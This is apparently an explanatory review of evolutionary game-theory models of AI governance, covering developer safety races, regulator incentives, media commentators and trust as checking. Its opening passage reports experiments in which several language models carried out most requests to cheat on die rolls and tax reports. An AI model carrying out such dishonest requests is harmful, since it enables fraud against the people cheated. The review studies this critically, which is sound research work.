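Language models may also be more likely than people to carry out dishonest requests. In a further experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all since superseded, carried out about 95% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls and about 60% in a similar task about tax. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, even though they earned more by complying.

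Someone who lies about a die roll in these tasks gains money for certain and has no group to let down, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no social component. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, someone who programs an agent never to pay risks their own money as well as the group's. People who choose cooperative agents there might therefore still delegate dishonestly when cheating is safe.

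How people give instructions also matters. In the die task, dishonesty rose least when people spelled out every report, and the programmable agents of 2022 and 2025 most resemble that version. Neither collective-risk experiment let people give an agent a vague goal, such as maximising their earnings, so the cooperation seen in them may not extend to agents that work out the details themselves.

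## Models of AI developers, regulators, users and the media

In his coauthored models of AI governance, Fernández Domingos uses the same imitation method as in his earlier models to study when AI companies, regulators and the public would behave well. Unlike the delegation experiments, these models have no human participants. Their payoffs are assumptions, so the results show what follows from those assumptions and do not measure how any company or regulator behaves. Most of the models come from a collaboration around The Anh Han of Teesside University. The papers have 11 to 24 authors, so it is hard to tell what any one person contributed.

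### The race between developers

The work began with a model of the AI race in *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), who included Lenaerts but not Fernández Domingos. Two developers compete for a large prize. Building safely costs extra, and a developer that skips safety works $s$ times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together share it. A developer that always skips safety loses its winnings to a setback with probability $p_r$, and one that skips it half the time runs half that risk.

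Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize is so large that other income hardly matters. If the prize is 1 and a race between two safe developers lasts one unit of time, each earns 0.5 per unit of time. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and earn $0.75(1-p_r)$ each on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns $1.5(1-p_r)$ on average, and the safe one earns nothing.

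At a setback risk of 60%, these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that skips safety earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a safe rival, and 0.3 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. Both developers therefore skip safety and earn 0.3 each, although they would earn 0.5 each if both were safe.

In general, developers are better off if all of them are safe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

but copying favours safe developers only when

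$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

With $s = 1.5$, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they don't, and regulation would help them. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development gives the higher payoff and regulation would do harm.

That last conclusion depends on whose payoffs are counted. The model averages the developers' own earnings, so it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. The team also tested a version in which developers share the damage from a setback. The thresholds stayed the same, but that version also leaves out harm to the public.

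In a long race, income earned before the prize counts for more, and safe strategies do well at levels of risk where they would lose a short race. Punishing unsafe developers unconditionally can hold back useful innovation in a short race, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022).

Fernández Domingos coauthored a later race model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) credits it to "Domingos and Han" and describes four strategies. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and the other two copy the rival's last move, one after opening safe and the other after opening unsafe. When the maximum setback risk is 10%, the always-unsafe strategy is the most common. At 60%, the most common strategy opens unsafe and then copies, and at 90% it opens safe and then copies.

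The model probably comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses the same strategies and compares them with people playing the race. The fitted model correctly predicts the direction of the main effect, which is less unsafe play at the highest risk. But the differences between risk levels were not statistically significant in the regressions. A rival's previous move predicted a player's choice much more clearly.

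### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2026) models regulators as players with their own interests, as private audit firms might be. In a race model, by contrast, regulation is imposed from outside. Fernández Domingos is one of the paper's 11 authors.

Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts an AI system or doesn't. The developer builds it safely, at an extra cost $c_P$, or unsafely. The regulator enforces the rules, at a cost $c_R$, or doesn't. A user gets $b_U$ from safe AI and $\varepsilon b_U$ from unsafe AI, where a negative $\varepsilon$ means that unsafe AI does harm. If the user has adopted an unsafe system, an enforcing regulator fines the developer $u$ and pays $v$ to do so.

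Let $x$ be the share of users who adopt, $y$ the share of developers who are safe and $z$ the share of regulators who enforce. The advantage of the cooperative choice is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{users:} \quad & b_U\,(y + \varepsilon(1-y)) \\
\text{developers:} \quad & u\,x\,z - c_P \\
\text{regulators:} \quad & -c_R - x(1-y)\,v
\end{aligned}$$

Regulators always get a lower payoff from enforcing than from not enforcing, so under the replicator equation enforcement dies out. Developers then drop safety, and users adopt AI only if unsafe AI still benefits them. Raising the fine doesn't change this outcome because no regulators are left to impose it.

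One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward $b_{fo}$ for each offender they catch. Alalawi and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives an example with $c_P = 0.5$, $u = 1.5$, $c_R = 0.5$ and $b_{fo} - v = 1.5$. If all users adopt, the regulators' advantage becomes $-0.5 + 1.5(1-y)$, which is positive only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain from safety only while more than a third of regulators enforce.

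These two conditions produce a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators benefit from catching them, so enforcement spreads. Developers respond by becoming safe, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. Averaged over a full cycle, two thirds of developers are safe and a third of regulators enforce.

The cycle can continue indefinitely if unsafe AI still benefits users. If it harms them, they may stop using AI when too many developers are unsafe. For instance, when unsafe AI does as much harm as safe AI does good ($\varepsilon = -1$), adoption falls whenever fewer than half of developers are safe. Once nobody adopts AI, developers have no incentive to be safe and regulators have no incentive to enforce the rules, so the populations remain in that state.

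The other remedy is conditional trust, in which users adopt an AI system only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator who doesn't enforce then loses its own income $b_R$, which it receives only when someone adopts the system. Its advantage from enforcing becomes

$$-c_R + b_R\,x + (b_{fo} - v)\,x(1-y)$$

The table compares the remedies when every user is willing to adopt, with $b_R = 4$ and $v = 0.5$.

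| Version | Gain from enforcing if all developers are safe | Gain if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reward for catching offenders | −0.5 | 1 |
| Reward and conditional trust | 3.5 | 5 |
| The same, but enforcement costs 5 | −1 | 0.5 |

When users' trust is conditional and enforcement costs are low, regulators keep enforcing even when no developers are unsafe, which breaks the cycle. If enforcement costs 5, regulators benefit from it only while more than two thirds of developers are unsafe. At that cost, conditional trust can even reduce adoption, because users reject unsafe AI that would have benefited them somewhat.

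(The preprint also contains a slip. It lists full adoption with safe developers and no enforcement as stable when unsafe AI harms users. Its own eigenvalues contradict this, since a developer in that state saves 0.5 by dropping safety and faces no fine.)

This result depends mainly on the assumption by Alalawi and colleagues that regulators' funding rises with adoption, as it might under a tax on AI sales. With a fixed budget, $b_R$ would drop out of the comparison and the cycle would return. If all developers are safe, regulators also gain from enforcement only once an eighth of users are willing to adopt. In a finite population, conditional users can reach that share by chance, because a conditional user who meets no enforcing regulator loses nothing by waiting.

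Each game also has only one developer, so the developer cannot fall behind a less careful rival. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between companies.

### What the media can add

Conditional trust assumes that users know which regulators do their job. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population to supply that information: journalists and other commentators, who have interests of their own. A commentator can investigate, at a cost $c_I$, and always get the answer right. Or it can guess and be wrong with probability $p_w$. If users follow its advice, a correct recommendation earns it a reputational benefit $b_I$ and a wrong one costs it $c_w$. Investigating therefore pays when

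$$c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w)$$

In the team's example, a guess is wrong half the time and a mistake costs 1. If investigating costs 0.5, any reputational benefit is enough. If it costs 5, the benefit has to exceed 9, more than twice what a user gains from safe AI.

When commentators investigate developers, users can adopt safe systems and avoid unsafe ones. An unsafe developer then sells nothing, so safety pays whenever sales are worth more than its extra cost, with no fine required. Regulators stop enforcing because they have nothing to add, and this outcome is stable. In that sense, reporting can replace regulation. (The preprint's list of stable states puts unsafe developers and active regulators here instead, which its eigenvalues again rule out.)

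When commentators investigate regulators, they supply the reputations that conditional trust depends on. Full cooperation by all four groups is then stable only if commentators gain by investigating, the fine exceeds the cost of safety ($c_P < u$) and the regulator's income exceeds the cost of enforcement ($c_R < b_R$). The last two conditions come from the three-player model.

Reporting on developers seems the better option, since it needs neither fines nor working regulators. But the model assumes that investigators are perfectly accurate, which a journalist looking into a company's unreleased safety tests would struggle to be. The model also limits users to following or ignoring commentators, so they can't learn which ones are reliable. VUB also lists Fernández Domingos as a coauthor of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, a 2025 conference paper on reporting as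 a substitute for regulation.

Two of the papers let language models play the roles. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Mistral Large trusted and cooperated less in the three-player game than the evolutionary model predicts. Conditional trust sometimes made developers and regulators cooperate even less. In the media game, Balabanova and colleagues found that the same two systems mostly chose not to enforce when playing regulators, and investigated when playing commentators if the reputational benefit was high enough.

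Both systems date from 2024, and newer ones may play differently. In the media game, the prompt listed the payoffs for every combination of choices, so the results partly reflect how well a model reads a long table. They are weak evidence of what real regulators would do.

### Trust as checking less often

In all these models, trusting an AI system means adopting it. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users deal with the same developer for several rounds and can pay to check whether the developer's system is safe. The paper defines trust as checking less often, which separates it from adoption. Fernández Domingos is one of the paper's 24 authors.

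Some users always adopt the system without checking it, and some never adopt it. Others check in every round and stop adopting when they find the system unsafe. A trusting user also starts by checking every round, but after three safe rounds in a row checks with a probability of only 25%. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user checks 4.75 times on average instead of ten. A distrustful user checks less often after three unsafe rounds.

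Users who check have a large effect on developers. Suppose adoption is worth 4 a round to a developer, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. If users check, the unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses the customer, averaging 0.39 a round over ten rounds. Safety is therefore more profitable when at least about 11% of adopters check.

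The trouble is that checking wastes money once all developers are safe. Users who never check do slightly better, so others copy them, and when too few people check, unsafe development pays again. A penalty larger than the cost of safety prevents this. Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe | unsafe AI harms users |
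| Everyone adopts unsafe AI | unsafe AI still benefits users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts safe AI | the penalty is above the cost of safety |

If unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is high, both non-adoption and safe adoption are stable, and which one results depends on the starting point. Safe adoption is easier to reach when checking is affordable.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated the weak penalty of 0.1. When the checking cost was low, all developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, which is a quarter of the benefit of safe AI, adoption collapsed. Universal safety is temporary unless the checking cost is zero, because users who never check can still spread.

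The team then replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which each simulated user and developer learns by trial and error. Developers often stayed safe at higher checking costs, but the share that did depended on the learning settings. With slow learning and a 10% chance of trying a random strategy, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. With faster learning and a 0.1% chance, all of them were unsafe at a cost of 1.

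A more serious weakness is that each developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. A user who has seen three safe rounds therefore knows that the developer is safe and can stop checking without risk. The model leaves out developers who behave well until users stop checking and then cut corners, surely the case that worries people most about trust.

### The policy advice and its basis

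The advice drawn from these models mostly aims to make oversight cheaper and more visible. Alalawi and colleagues want governments to build their own capacity to assess AI systems, subsidise promising evaluators and help users tell which regulators are effective. Balabanova and colleagues call for transparency from companies and regulators as well as in AI systems. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits, standard documentation and penalties large enough to outweigh the cost of safety.

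Some of this follows directly from the equations. A lower $c_R$ makes enforcement easier to sustain, and a fine below the cost of compliance won't deter a developer who cares only about money, though the second point is obvious without a model. It is less obvious that a regulator rewarded only for catching offenders loses its incentive to enforce the rules once developers comply. Other suggestions in the preprint of *Trust AI regulation?*, such as registering AI models and monitoring the size of training runs, may be sensible, but the model includes neither.

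The small number of strategies limits the advice further. Alalawi and colleagues note that users in their model can't choose between competing AI systems and that companies can't move to a country with lighter rules. Either option could change the effect of a fine or a good reputation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* adds that existing race models largely assume a single winner, although open and proprietary AI models now coexist and serve different customers.

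The models' parameter values, such as a safety cost of 0.5 for a developer and an adoption benefit of 4 for a regulator, are illustrative rather than measured. Changing one value can reverse the outcome, as when enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5. Applying the models to a real regulator would require estimates of at least what compliance costs companies, how often violations are discovered and how the regulator's budget responds to its performance. None of the papers fits its model to such field data.
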